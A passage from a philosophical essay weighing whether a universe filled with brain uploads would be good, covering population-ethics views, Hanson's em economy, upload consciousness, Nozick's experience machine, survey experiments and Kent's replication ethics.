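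*Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that the total view has a more troubling implication, known as the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is that enough lives barely worth living can make up for any number of hellish ones. This matters in practice because a very large civilisation would probably contain an enormous amount of extreme suffering even if such suffering were rare. If one upload in a billion had a life of torment, there would be 10^45 such lives, or 10^34 for every person who has ever lived. Even if each of them cancelled a million good lives, the total would drop by only a thousandth, and a defender who relies on the total would have to call the result a triumph. The upload future is stipulated to contain only contented people, but nobody could build a civilisation that size and be sure that no one in it would be tormented.

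Critical-level views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by counting only the wellbeing above some positive threshold. A life below the threshold makes the world worse, even if the person living it is glad to be alive. The verdict on the upload future then depends almost entirely on where the threshold is. In this example, an upload's life has a wellbeing of 10 and a life on the small, happy Earth has a wellbeing of 20:

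| Threshold | Value of the upload future | Value of the small, happy Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the total view) | 10^55 | 2 × 10^18 |
| 9 | 10^54 | 1.1 × 10^18 |
| 11 | −10^54 | 9 × 10^17 |

Moving the threshold from 9 to 11 turns one of the best futures anyone has described into one of the worst. Nobody can measure wellbeing precisely enough to know whether a contented upload is above or below such a threshold, so people who hold this view should be very unsure about the upload future and also think the stakes are enormous.

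The last row of the table also implies that a universe of tortured people can be better than a universe of people who like their lives. With a threshold of 11, a tortured life with a wellbeing of −100 counts as −111, and 10^50 of those add up to about −10^52. The contented uploads total −10^54, which is a hundred times worse. This ranking is hard to believe, and it seems at least as bad for critical-level views as the Repugnant Conclusion is for the total view.

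People with person-affecting views don't see creating a happy person as a benefit. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." On a strict version of this view, the 10^54 new lives add no value, and the upload future is good only to the extent that it benefits people who already exist.

Existing people could benefit greatly from uploading because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, they could gain subjective years by running faster. But they wouldn't need galaxies to do this. Suppose everyone alive today, about 10^10 people, became an upload and ran a million times faster than a brain does. If power use rises in proportion to speed, they would need as much power as 10^16 uploads at normal speed. On Newberry's figures, 1% of the Sun's output supports 10^23. The power needed per unit of speed would rise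 as hardware approached its limits, but even if they needed a thousand times more in total, one star would be enough. A strict person-affecting view doesn't condemn filling 20 billion galaxies with new people, but it gives us no reason to do it.

Few people hold the strict version, given what it implies about climate change. A common asymmetric alternative holds that we have strong reasons not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. On this view, creating the uploads only adds risk, because the good lives don't count in its favor, while any that go wrong, even one in a billion, count fully against it. Another version requires only that the future as a whole contain more wellbeing than suffering. Happy uploads then have value because they offset misery elsewhere, but once the balance is positive, there is no reason to add more.

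The upload future is a clear success on the total view and on critical-level views with a low enough threshold. On the other views, it ranges from neutral to horrific. Someone unsure which view is right might still lean towards the upload future, because the views that favour it assign it such enormous value. But it's controversial whether a theory should get more influence just because it assigns larger values.

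### Lives that look poor from outside

Everything above assumes that uploads have comfortable lives, which isn't guaranteed. Copying a mind is nearly free, so if nobody restricts it, employers can keep adding workers until wages fall to the cost of running the hardware. The economist Robin Hanson describes such a world in *The Age of Em* (2016) ("em" is short for brain emulation). Most of its inhabitants are copies of a few extremely able and hard-working people. They work for much of their waking lives and earn just enough to exist, and many are temporary copies who end after completing a task that takes a few hours.

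Hanson doesn't think this is a dystopia. Poverty in a virtual world involves no hunger, dirt or disease, and a beautiful view takes about as much computing as an ugly one. The workers mostly love their jobs, because employers chose to copy people who do. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes him advising readers who dislike this world to look at it first "from the point of view of its typical residents", and to listen to what those residents would criticise about us.

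An earlier post by Hanson, "Poor Folks Do Smile", makes a similar case about a distant future in which nearly everyone lives close to subsistence. In the discussion on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, the defence is that real poor people suffer compared with the rich but not compared with never existing. It would be better if they were richer, but it doesn't follow that the world would be better without them. This seems right as far as it goes. Someone who concludes that a family living on a few dollars a day should never have been born is seriously mistaken about their lives.

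One critic in that thread replies that poverty today means preventable infant deaths, malnutrition and work that amounts to slavery, so people horrified by a vast poor future are extrapolating sensibly from what they know. The objection is weaker for uploads, who can't starve. Another critic thinks Hanson should have asked whether poor people would give up their own existence if that made everyone else better off, rather than whether they would rather be dead. That might be a fairer test of whether the number of lives should matter more than their quality, but it's an odd thing to ask of anyone, and plenty of rich people would also refuse.

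The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote the Slate Star Codex review, disagrees more deeply. He accepts it's hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who are really happy working eighteen hours a day, but notes that *Brave New World* also has full employment, plenty of food and little crime, and readers don't want to live there. He also distrusts people who approve in advance of whatever their descendants will value, because they tend to imagine values slightly more progressive than their own and get angry at anyone who imagines something worse. He admits his values might be "provincial and arbitrary", the same charge the LessWrong commenter made, but says he would defend them anyway.

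Alexander then asks what competition would do to these minds over time. An employer could give every upload the simulated equivalent of a stimulant, without the bodily side effects. It could also switch off the upload's sex drive and control its reward centres directly. After enough of this, the upload would never have, or want to have, a thought about anything except its task. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between that world and an economy in which machines trade with each other and no people are left.

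Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Alexander is himself the sort of worker an upload economy would want many copies of, since he has a demanding full-time job and also writes long, careful essays. Hanson finds it strange to see no value in workaholic uploads when most of the people we admire are workaholics. He also argues that employers would have good reason to keep the human traits Alexander worries about losing, because breaks make people more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and friendship help people cooperate.

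That is a reasonable reply about the period Hanson describes, which lasts a year or two by the calendar, but he says he offers no long-term assurances. A commenter under his post points out that any company would prefer an upload that did the same work with 10% less processing power. If engineers made 44 successive cuts of that size, each worker would run on about 1% of the original processing power. It would be surprising if love and daydreaming survived all 44 cuts. The defence of modest lives works best for a civilisation that has somehow stopped competing in this way, or that forbids removing certain things from a mind.

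### More wellbeing from the same energy

The defenders have a better argument for giving the resources to uploads in particular. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds could get far more wellbeing than we do from the same energy and materials. Some apply to any upload, including one psychologically just like us.

The simplest reason to favor uploads is that they need fewer resources. An upload needs no farmland, plumbing or aircraft, and its housing is simulated. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case where the energy that keeps one human alive for a month would keep ten digital minds going for a year, which is 120 times as much life from the same energy. If the figure is anywhere near right, a future limited to biological bodies would have less than 1% of the lives it could have had.

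Digital minds could also have a better balance of pleasure and pain than we do. Evolution made our pleasures brief and conditional. Food stops being pleasant once we're full, and most things get dull with repetition. A few moments in a fire can end all an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating helps it nearly as much. Shulman and Bostrom think this may be why our worst pains seem stronger than our best pleasures. They also think an engineered mind might have pleasures as intense as the pain of the worst torture.

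Some of the possible gains have nothing to do with pleasure. A digital mind could sustain more and deeper friendships for much longer than we can. It could pursue projects too elaborate for anyone who gets tired or distracted, and it could begin life with perfect moral motivation, whereas every human adult has done things they shouldn't have. So people who value friendship, achievement and virtue for their own sake would also have reasons to prefer digital minds.

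But much of the list helps critics of the upload future more than its defenders. An ordinary upload could be copied, run fast and have low living costs. The larger improvements require changing the mind, and radical changes risk destroying the person it was copied from. Designing a new mind from scratch avoids that problem. Shulman and Bostrom also ask how wellbeing grows with the size of a mind. If it grows more slowly than the resources the mind needs, huge numbers of tiny minds would be best, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones would be. Human-sized minds would be best only if something special happens at about our scale, which would be quite a coincidence.

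Shulman and Bostrom point out that on many views that value creating good lives, failing to create such efficient minds would be an existential catastrophe. A defender of the upload future can use this point against people who want only biological humans in the future. But a critic can reply that, by the same reasoning, settling for uploads would be a catastrophe if hedonium or something stranger could produce more value from the same resources.

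Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which the most efficient minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing. Across the reachable universe, the human share would be two million galaxies, which would make ordinary humans so rich that they might get more than 90% of what they could want. Defenders of uploads could make the same offer to anyone who wants to keep a body.

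### Whether anyone is there

These arguments apply only if uploads have experiences. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) complains that Hanson claims to avoid the philosophy of mind but bases his book on the assumption that uploads are as human as we are. A commenter on Overcoming Bias says that a simulated personality is no more a person than a simulated earthquake is an earthquake.

People disagree about whether experience is more like adding or more like the shaking of an earthquake. A simulated earthquake doesn't knock anything down, but a simulated calculator really does add, because adding only requires getting from inputs to outputs in the right way, whatever the calculator is made of.

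Functionalists think simulating a mind is more like simulating addition, where the simulation really does add. They define a mental state by what it does. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury causes and that makes you wince, worry and pull your hand away. Computational functionalists hold, more specifically, that the relevant activity is computation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that people often treat these two views as one, and that the usual argument for the computational view takes more steps than it seems to. It begins with the physical Church–Turing thesis, which is roughly that a computer could simulate any physical process. Brains obey the laws of physics, so a computer could simulate a brain. Each step is contestable, and the argument shows only that a brain could be simulated. Computational functionalists still have to argue that running the right computation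 is enough for experience.

The best-known argument for that last step is a thought experiment about gradual brain replacement. A surgeon replaces your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, until your whole brain is artificial. You notice nothing and behave as before. If experience requires biology, yours must have faded or vanished along the way, yet at every stage you would have sincerely insisted that the sky looked as blue as ever. It seems very implausible that someone whose mind works perfectly could be completely wrong about whether they are experiencing anything, so the more natural conclusion is that the experience was there throughout.

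You don't have to be a materialist to accept this. David Chalmers, who developed a well-known version of the argument, thinks consciousness is something over and above the physical, but he still expects a sufficiently faithful upload to be conscious. Ned Block, a materialist, thinks only biological minds can be conscious.

The replacement story doesn't obviously answer an objection from integrated information theory. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, which it measures as Φ (phi). *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) explains that the theory requires a causal structure that standard computers lack. Chips wired in place of neurons might preserve the brain's structure, but a program on an ordinary computer doesn't, because the hardware fetches numbers from memory, changes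 them and puts them back, whatever it is simulating. If the theory is right, an upload on such a machine would feel nothing even while describing its happiness perfectly, though the same mind on hardware built like a brain might be conscious.

Biological naturalists think consciousness requires the right kind of living system, not just the right wiring. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) links the growing interest in this view to machines that can pass for human in conversation without being conscious, which have shaken people's confidence in computational functionalism. Those machines are less relevant to uploads, because an upload copies the process behind what people say, while a chatbot only imitates the words. Biological naturalists also need to explain *which* biological feature matters and why a computer couldn't have it. The paper suggests that the view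 may be most useful as a guide to which kinds of information processing are crucial for consciousness. If so, a more detailed upload could include them.

Expert opinion leans towards the functionalists. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, how likely it was that various computer systems could in principle have subjective experiences. The median answer was 88% for brain simulations (the average was 81.3%) and 70% for machine-learning systems. These figures are probably higher than they would be among experts in general, because people who find digital minds plausible were more likely to be in the sample. Caviola and Saad also mention a 2020 survey in which only about 36% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, although it was the most popular view.

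The question was also about what is possible in principle. A respondent who favoured integrated information theory could have answered 95% with hardware built like a brain in mind, and still expected uploads on ordinary computers to experience nothing.

### A universe that only seems happy

Suppose we take the survey's average at face value and give uploads an 81% chance of being conscious. Suppose also that the upload future scores 0.3 on the gamble scale if they are conscious and 0 if they aren't. Its expected value is

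0.81 × 0.3 + 0.19 × 0 ≈ 0.24.

If the uploads all run on the same kind of machine, probably either all of them are conscious or none are. So the discount, though it looks modest, means an 81% chance of 10^54 good lives and a 19% chance of none, rather than about a fifth of the uploads having no experiences.

The total view can justify accepting much worse odds than these. Biological people are certainly conscious, but they get only 1/120 as much life as uploads from the same energy. If the lives are equally good, uploads have the higher expected value whenever the chance that they are conscious is above 1/120, or about 0.8%. On this reasoning, someone who thought there was a 95% chance that uploads felt nothing should still fill every galaxy with them. Many people would find that reckless, and they could do so without disputing the arithmetic. They might reasonably refuse to stake everything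 on a single bet that will probably fail, or doubt that value keeps growing in proportion to the number of lives.

Philosophers call a being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experiences a zombie, and some longtermists call a future full of them a zombie universe. They count it as an existential risk because it could permanently waste nearly everything humanity might have achieved. It would look like a success. There would be weddings and symphonies and sincere-sounding speeches about how wonderful life had become, and all of it would be worth about as much as an empty universe. (Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would disagree, since a universe with no experience has no suffering in it either.)

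Humanity could move entirely into uploads without war or coercion. Suppose the first uploads report that they feel marvellous. Their friends follow them, because the virtual world is safer and more pleasant, and anyone who stays behind gets older and poorer by comparison. Methods that destroy the brain during scanning would kill each person who switched, and if uploads aren't conscious, humanity would gradually and voluntarily go extinct.

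If uploaded minds were not conscious, nobody could find out by asking them, because a faithful copy of a person who believes she is conscious will say that it is conscious, whether or not it is. Unlike most mistakes a civilisation could make, this one would not eventually hurt somebody who then complains.

Waiting would help if research could settle the question. On Ord's figures, spending a million years on consciousness research would mean losing only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies. If that research showed that uploads need a different kind of hardware to be conscious, the delay would have saved the whole future.

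We may never find out whether uploads are conscious, though. In that case, it is probably sensible not to put everyone on the same kind of machine. If two million galaxies went to biological people, at 1/120 of the uploads' efficiency, they would hold nearly 10^48 lives. This would reduce the future's value by about 0.01% if uploads are conscious. If they aren't, the universe would have about 8 × 10^36 people for everyone who has lived so far, instead of nobody.

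## The view that it is bad even if everyone is content

Some people would object to the upload future even if the uploads were certainly conscious and sincerely happy. They think a person can be content for her whole life and still have a bad one, for instance because her husband was software that felt nothing. This objection is separate from the concerns that somebody might be suffering or that the galaxies could have held more value.

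Whether this is possible depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call wellbeing.

### Three accounts of wellbeing

Mental-state theories hold that nothing can be good or bad for you unless it changes your experience. The best known is hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that people who hold such theories can agree that winning a Nobel Prize makes your life better, but only because of the experiences it leads to.

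Desire theorists think your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want, which is different from believing that you have it. If you want people to read your novel and the publisher secretly pulps every copy, your life has gone worse in that respect even if you never find out. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls this perhaps the most popular theory, and mentions an imaginary man, Stoicus, whose life seems to go well although it contains no sensory pleasure.

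On an objective-list theory, friendship, knowledge and achievement count whether or not you enjoy or want them. The three accounts judge the four versions of the upload future quite differently:

| Version | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Good, if the lives are pleasant | Good, if people get most of what they want | Good, since friendship, knowledge and achievement are all possible |
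| Copied | As good for each copy as for the original | Good, unless the person wanted to be unique | About as good as the original life, though few discoveries would be new |
| Solitary | As good as a shared life that feels the same | Poor, if the upload wants real friends | Poor, since there is no friendship and a lot of false belief |
| Adjusted | Good only if the contentment involves pleasure | Good, unless engineered desires don't count | Poor, if the uploads are content without friendship or knowledge |

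These judgements are about single lives, so they leave open whether a universe gets better as it gains more copies of the same life. Anyone who objects to a solitary life that is as pleasant as a shared one needs a reason to think hedonism is false, and most people who look for such a reason start with the experience machine.

### Nozick's experience machine

The thought experiment comes from Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. While you're inside, you don't know that none of it is happening. Everybody else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

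Nozick expected most of us to refuse, and he gave three reasons. First, we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, but he thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has been in the tank for years is brave, kind or witty, so he calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine confines us to a world that people have made, where we have no contact with any deeper reality.

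Adding features to the experience machine doesn't seem to help. Nozick imagines a transformation machine that turns you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, and a result machine that produces whatever effects your actions would have had on the world. He finds these machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us.

His reasons have much less force against the varied version of the upload future. An upload who writes a novel there has really written one, and her friends can read and criticize it. She makes choices that affect other people, so she can be as brave or as petty as anyone alive now. The worry about a man-made world applies only in part, because her friends' minds are copies of brains that nobody designed, and she can study mathematics or look at what is left of the sky through a telescope outside the computer. Some uploads would also have to power and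 repair the computers, which should keep them in contact with the physical world.

The solitary version is much closer to the tank. The upload isn't following a script, so if it gives up a career to nurse its dying mother, its kindness is real. But the mother doesn't exist, and the kindness helps nobody. The upload could prove a new theorem, but no other mind would ever learn of it.

In 1989 Nozick returned to the subject and asked what we would want for our children. He described a happy life in which a man's friends only pretend to admire his art, his wife has secret affairs, and his children detest him. Few of us would call this life wonderful just because it feels good from the inside. The man is happy because he thinks he is loved, and he wants that to be true. A solitary upload is slightly better off than this man because nobody is laughing at it, though it also has nobody who loves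 it.

Nozick also considered a tank in which everyone floats together and shares one coordinated illusion. He thought this "may not be as objectionable", but he still objected because he wanted contact with reality as well as the company of other people.

### Whether virtual worlds are real

David Chalmers thinks the inhabitants of a good virtual world would have both. In *Reality+* (2022) he argues that virtual objects are real digital objects. A virtual table is a pattern of bits in a computer that affects other patterns and the people who use it. So someone who sits down at it with a friend is having a real conversation at a real (though digital) table. Using an objective-list account of wellbeing, Chalmers argues that the things on the list are available in a perfect simulation, so a person could live a good life there.

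In *The Virtual Society*, a thesis that defends life in virtual reality, Rodley (2025) compares Nozick's tank with what Chalmers calls the reality machine. People in the reality machine know where they are, make their own choices, share the world with friends and family, and can leave. Chalmers writes that they can be "genuinely courageous or genuinely kind". He responds to Nozick's worry about man-made worlds by pointing out that many of us already live in cities, which are also man-made.

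Rodley agrees with the conclusion but doubts that the point about cities would satisfy Nozick. A person in a city can still see the sky and feel the wind, and the city and the rest of the physical world affect each other. If taking part in this larger system matters, a city differs from a simulation in an important way. In the upload future, though, very little of that system would remain, because computers would have replaced the planets and stars. Someone who values contact with things that nobody designed might therefore object more to the loss of every wild place than to the uploads' way of life, and could ask the builders to leave some galaxies alone.

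Rodley also notices that Chalmers's answer to Nozick depends on a controversial claim about what is real. If virtual tables are illusions, the answer may fail. But the varied version probably doesn't depend on that claim. Two people who play chess on a screen have played chess even if the pieces are illusions, and an insult in an online game can hurt a real person.

Even if Chalmers is right about virtual objects, his argument doesn't show that the solitary version is acceptable. A virtual chair is a good chair because it holds up your virtual body, which is all you wanted from it. But we want a friend to care whether we live or die, and a character that feels nothing can't care about us.

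### What people choose

For decades many philosophers thought the experience machine more or less refuted hedonism. They reasoned that most people refuse to plug in, and that the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for us in itself. But people might instead refuse because they worry that the machine would break, although the scenario rules this out, or because they prefer the life they already have.

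Psychologists call the second tendency status quo bias. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes a study in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and then let them swap for free. Only about 10% swapped, although about half should have received the one they liked less by chance.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested whether this bias explains the refusals by reversing the choice. He told undergraduates to imagine that their whole life so far had been a computer program, and asked whether they wanted to be unplugged. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose reality when they knew nothing about their real life, compared with only 13% when it was in a maximum-security prison and 50% when they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that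 our reluctance to plug in is no evidence that we value being in touch with reality. He defends the same position in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) and adds that people already find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life.

Only 24 students answered each version, so an observed 50% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13% as the share who choose reality when they are already in the machine, but that figure comes from the prison version, and most people would avoid prison whatever they think about reality. The design also has a problem, because reversing the choice makes the machine the familiar option and so shifts the bias towards staying. If about half of the students chose to leave anyway, reality probably mattered to some of them.

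Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. He surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students, each of whom saw one scenario. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84%) chose reality, though about a third of those 66 gave reasons that ignored the scenario's rules. About 80 others read about a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. When asked which would be better for Boris from now on, ignoring everyone else, 55% chose the machine.

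But Boris would be much happier in the machine, so someone could choose it for him while thinking that reality matters too. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that both lives would be equally happy and gave it to 81 people recruited online. This time 73 of them, or 90%, chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

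The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious mistake not to let people answer that the lives were equally good. This seems too harsh, because Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A better objection is that people gave up nothing by choosing the real life in this version, so even someone who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should choose it, in case hedonism is false. The result shows that nearly everyone gives reality some weight, but that weight could be very small.

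Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29% of people would use the experience machine, but 53% would take a pill that provided the pleasure without changing what they perceived. Someone who takes the pill still lives among actual friends but feels better than events justify. Part of the difference may be that we're used to pills, but the result fits the idea that people mind losing touch with their surroundings more than having feelings they haven't earned.

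The results most relevant to uploads come from Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). He described a machine that serves only one person, with enhanced versions of all their favourite people but nobody real. He asked 140 American adults whether accepting a permanent place would be best for them, and 42% said it would. In a version given to 101 other people, their family and friends had all accepted places in their own machines and would never be in contact again, and 68% said accepting would be best for them.

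Much of what looks like attachment to reality may therefore be attachment to particular people. The 68% may still have thought simulated friends were worse than real ones, since their real friends were gone whatever they chose, and refusing would have left them without the imitations too.

In all these studies, people were choosing a life for one person. Inglis (2021) asked students at a Chinese university about a whole world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that provides constant pure pleasure but no virtual reality. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that we should try to reach. Inglis's machine is closer to hedonium than to uploads, but the result suggests that people don't judge a civilisation only by how good its members feel.

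The experiments show that Nozick's original scenario exaggerated how much people care about reality, but that most people care about it somewhat. They provide very little evidence about the varied version, because nobody offered the participants a virtual world shared with their real friends.

They also don't show that a solitary life would be worse than no life. Nozick asked whether plugging in would be the best life possible. Suppose someone is indifferent between a real life with 10 units of happiness and a life in the machine with 20. If the goods simply add up, contact with reality and real people is worth 10 units to her. A solitary upload with 10 units of happiness then has a life half as good as that of an equally happy upload who lives with others, and a future that would score 0.3 with shared lives scores 0.15 with solitary ones. This is a large loss, but the future is still far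 better than an empty universe.

### One mind and a cast of characters

People who dislike the solitary version usually object that the upload has false beliefs about the most important things in its life and that it is alone. It helps to consider these complaints separately.

The builders could deal with the first complaint by telling the upload the truth. An uploaded widow, for example, might know that the man at breakfast is a program modelled on her late husband, and prefer this to eating alone. She isn't deceived, and it would be rather presumptuous to tell her she is making a mistake. But she still has nobody to talk to who will remember the conversation fondly. The truth would also make many uploads miserable, so a builder who wanted contented minds would have a strong reason to lie to them.

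The asymmetry is much worse across the whole upload future, where 10^44 minds would exist at any one time and most would be devoted to somebody, but nobody would be devoted to them. Nozick wondered whether it was worse for a person in the experience machine that others didn't share his world, or that he was cut off from the world they shared. In the solitary version, no shared world would remain, so nobody could be rescued by being let back into it.

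Hedonists can accept all this and ask which arrangement produces more pleasure. In a shared society, friends need no extra energy, because each person is somebody else's company. A solitary upload needs energy for itself and for its simulated characters, even if simulating a friend's behaviour takes less energy than running a conscious friend. Suppose the characters add 10% to the energy each upload needs but make it 20% happier, because they never move away, fall ill or lose interest. The same energy then yields 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09, times as much happiness, and a hedonist who holds the total view should prefer to isolate everybody. If the characters add 30% to the energy needed for the same gain in happiness, the hedonist should prefer real company.

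We also don't know whether anyone could build friends who are completely convincing but feel nothing. A simulated wife would have to remember forty years of marriage, notice when something was wrong and occasionally say things nobody could have predicted. Computational functionalists should at least suspect that a program capable of all this has experiences. If it does, the solitary upload isn't alone, but it is living among people created to please it. Many of us would find this more disturbing than companions who feel nothing.

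### Minds designed to be satisfied

Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for desires that shrink to fit what is available. In the fable, a fox that can't reach the grapes decides they were probably sour. Similarly, a woman whose family never let her go to school may sincerely say that she doesn't want an education, but hardly anyone would take this as proof that she lost nothing.

In the adjusted version, the uploads are deliberately made content. Whether their contentment shows that their lives are good depends on how it came about. Suppose ordinary people say they're content 90% of the time when their lives are good and 30% of the time when their lives are bad. Hearing someone say she's content then triples the odds that her life is good. Adjusted uploads would say they're content in both cases, so hearing it from them doesn't change the odds.

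A hedonist can reply that this treats contentment as a sign of a good life, when it is really what makes a life good. If feeling good is all there is to a good life, it doesn't matter why somebody feels good. This is a fair reply for uploads that have been given more pleasure. But being satisfied is different from feeling pleasure, and the easiest way to satisfy a mind might be to remove whatever makes it complain. That could produce an upload that stares at a grey wall, enjoys nothing and wants nothing to change, which a hedonist has no reason to value.

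Desire theorists have more trouble explaining what is bad about this future, because an upload that wants only what it has gets everything it wants. *AI Wellbeing* describes one possible restriction, the philosopher Heathwood's view that satisfying a desire is good for you only if you are genuinely attracted to the thing you desire. On this view, an upload that had merely stopped objecting to its grey wall wouldn't benefit from having it, but one that had come to love the wall would. Another restriction is to count only the desires that people would have if they were well informed and nobody had interfered with them.

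This second test is easier to apply to uploads than it usually is, because each upload started as a copy of a particular person who could have been asked first. Most people with severe depression would probably agree to an edit that removed it, but few people would agree to one that made them stop caring whether their children were real. The test can't be applied to minds designed from scratch, since there is no earlier person to ask.

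Nozick would probably say that even agreement isn't enough. He thought that connection with reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important. If so, removing a person's desire for it leaves them just as badly off and also makes them unable to notice.

But none of us chose all of our wants. Evolution made us love sugar and children, and people don't regret being unable to navigate by sonar like a bat. People have also long admired those who train themselves to want little. So the uploads' lives can't be bad just because somebody engineered their desires. If an adjusted upload has close friends, interesting work and a good understanding of its world, and the adjustment only keeps it from envying its neighbours, its life might be better than most of ours.

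The more practical objection is that such a civilisation would stop finding its own mistakes. This should worry even a hedonist, because uploads that are perfectly happy with 5 units of wellbeing have no reason to look for a way of life that would give them 50.

### When nothing needs doing

Suppose the builders avoid all these problems, and the uploads have real friends, true beliefs and desires of their own. They might still have nothing to do. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what would give people a purpose once technology could do everything better than they could. Most imagined utopias still have problems but handle them more fairly, whereas Bostrom imagines one where every problem has been solved.

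In a review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that people with this technology could avoid boredom by altering their brains to feel endless bliss or an overwhelming sense of meaning. The real difficulty is that this feels like cheating, and Bostrom offers a series of alternatives for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating.

Someone who only wants to avoid raw bliss could spend eternity on art and science, with an enhanced ability to appreciate them. If she ran out of interesting art, she could change her standards slightly so that finer differences became interesting. This is a mild form of the adjusted version, except that she makes the change herself. Other pleasures don't run out in the same way. Bostrom suggests that your 162,330th cup of tea may be worth as much as one you drank a century earlier.

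People who need a challenge could turn to sports and games. Helicopters can already take people up mountains, and climbers don't think this makes climbing pointless. Someone who needs to make a difference to others is harder to satisfy. Bostrom suggests, among other things, that another person could promise to be sad unless you climb the mountain. You would then have a reason to climb it, and she would have the satisfaction of giving you one. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky. People with the strictest requirements would be left with things that only they can do, such as religious observance, or honouring a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her.

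Alexander doubts that even these would survive. If scientists could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you could lift, a weightlifting contest would have no suspense. If everyone had a robot body, the richest person would buy the best one and win. And if people learned which religion was true, going to church might feel like filing a tax return. He also isn't sure he could write a story about people in such a world whose lives seemed happy and meaningful to us.

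The varied version may have a better answer than either of them gives. People need many things from one another that a machine can't provide, partly because they want a particular person to do them. If your brother wants you at his wedding, a perfect replica of you won't do. Uploads with ordinary human attachments would still need one another in this way, however rich they became. Solitary uploads wouldn't have this source of purpose, because nobody would care whether they were there.

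The shape of a life may also matter. Nozick argued that most of us would prefer a life that gets happier to one that gets less happy, even if the total happiness is the same, and would give up some happiness to have it. An upload that gets everything on its first day cannot become happier. But Nozick admitted that people might choose the declining life if it contained vastly more happiness, and they could choose a life that is wonderful from start to finish for the same reason. Rodley calls the general suspicion that a world could have too much choice and comfort for our own good "too-goodism", and argues against it.

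Alexander's favourite part of *Deep Utopia* is a passing suggestion about zones where utopia is suspended, so that nobody rescues you if you fall into a crevasse. He immediately sees that someone lying in the crevasse will shout that they've changed their mind. He also considers a gentler option, which is to spend a century as Napoleon with little or no memory of your former life. This is Nozick's experience machine again, except that people would plug in to escape a life in which nothing could go wrong.

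## Whether copies of the same life add value

People who dislike the upload future often say that it would "tile" the universe, which suggests identical units repeated everywhere. The word fits a universe filled with copies of one person or a few, but not one where different people live in shared societies. If these critics object to repetition, much of their criticism might not apply to the more varied universe.

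### One life many times, or many lives once

The physicist Adrian Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, offers a thought experiment that separates repetition from everything else. Several 21-year-olds, one of them called Alice, are about to die of a disease that has spared their brains. Programmers can scan the brains and continue the lives as software. They have four options:

- run Alice's life *N* times at once, on separate computers
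- run Alice's life *N* times in a row
- run the lives of *N* different people at once
- run the lives of *N* different people in a row

All the lives are equally good. Nobody outside observes them, and no run affects any other. Every run of Alice gets the same surroundings and the same random numbers, so the runs match in every detail. Some people will think a life with simulated company is too poor to be worth running. For them, Kent replaces Alice with a large community that lasts for generations, and the choice is between running one community *N* times and running *N* different communities.

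Kent finds no good reason to care whether the lives run at the same time or one after another, provided that nothing interrupts the series. It's harder to say whether the lives should differ. If each life has value *V*, then *N* runs of one person's life, say Alice's, are worth *NV*, and so are *N* different lives. The copies would also take less work to make, because the programmers would scan one brain and optimise one program. Someone who just adds up the value of the lives should therefore choose the copies of Alice.

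Many people feel that copies of a life count for less than different lives, and Kent distinguishes two forms of this view. "Replication inferiority" is the claim that *N* runs of the same simulated life are worth less than *N* different lives. "Replication futility" is the stronger claim that the *N* runs are worth no more than a single run. Kent finds at least the weaker claim hard to resist. He would be glad to have an extra year of life as an upload, but hardly any more grateful if the programmers promised to run the same year again somewhere else.

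The usual explanation for diminishing returns is that we get tired of things, so an eleventh orange is worth less than the first. That doesn't apply to copies of Alice, because the programmers never meet them and each Alice is living her life for the first time. Fairness might explain part of the feeling, since it seems unjust to give Alice *N* lives while the other patients get none. But this wouldn't apply if the alternative to more Alices were new people who don't exist yet.

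### Lives that are almost the same

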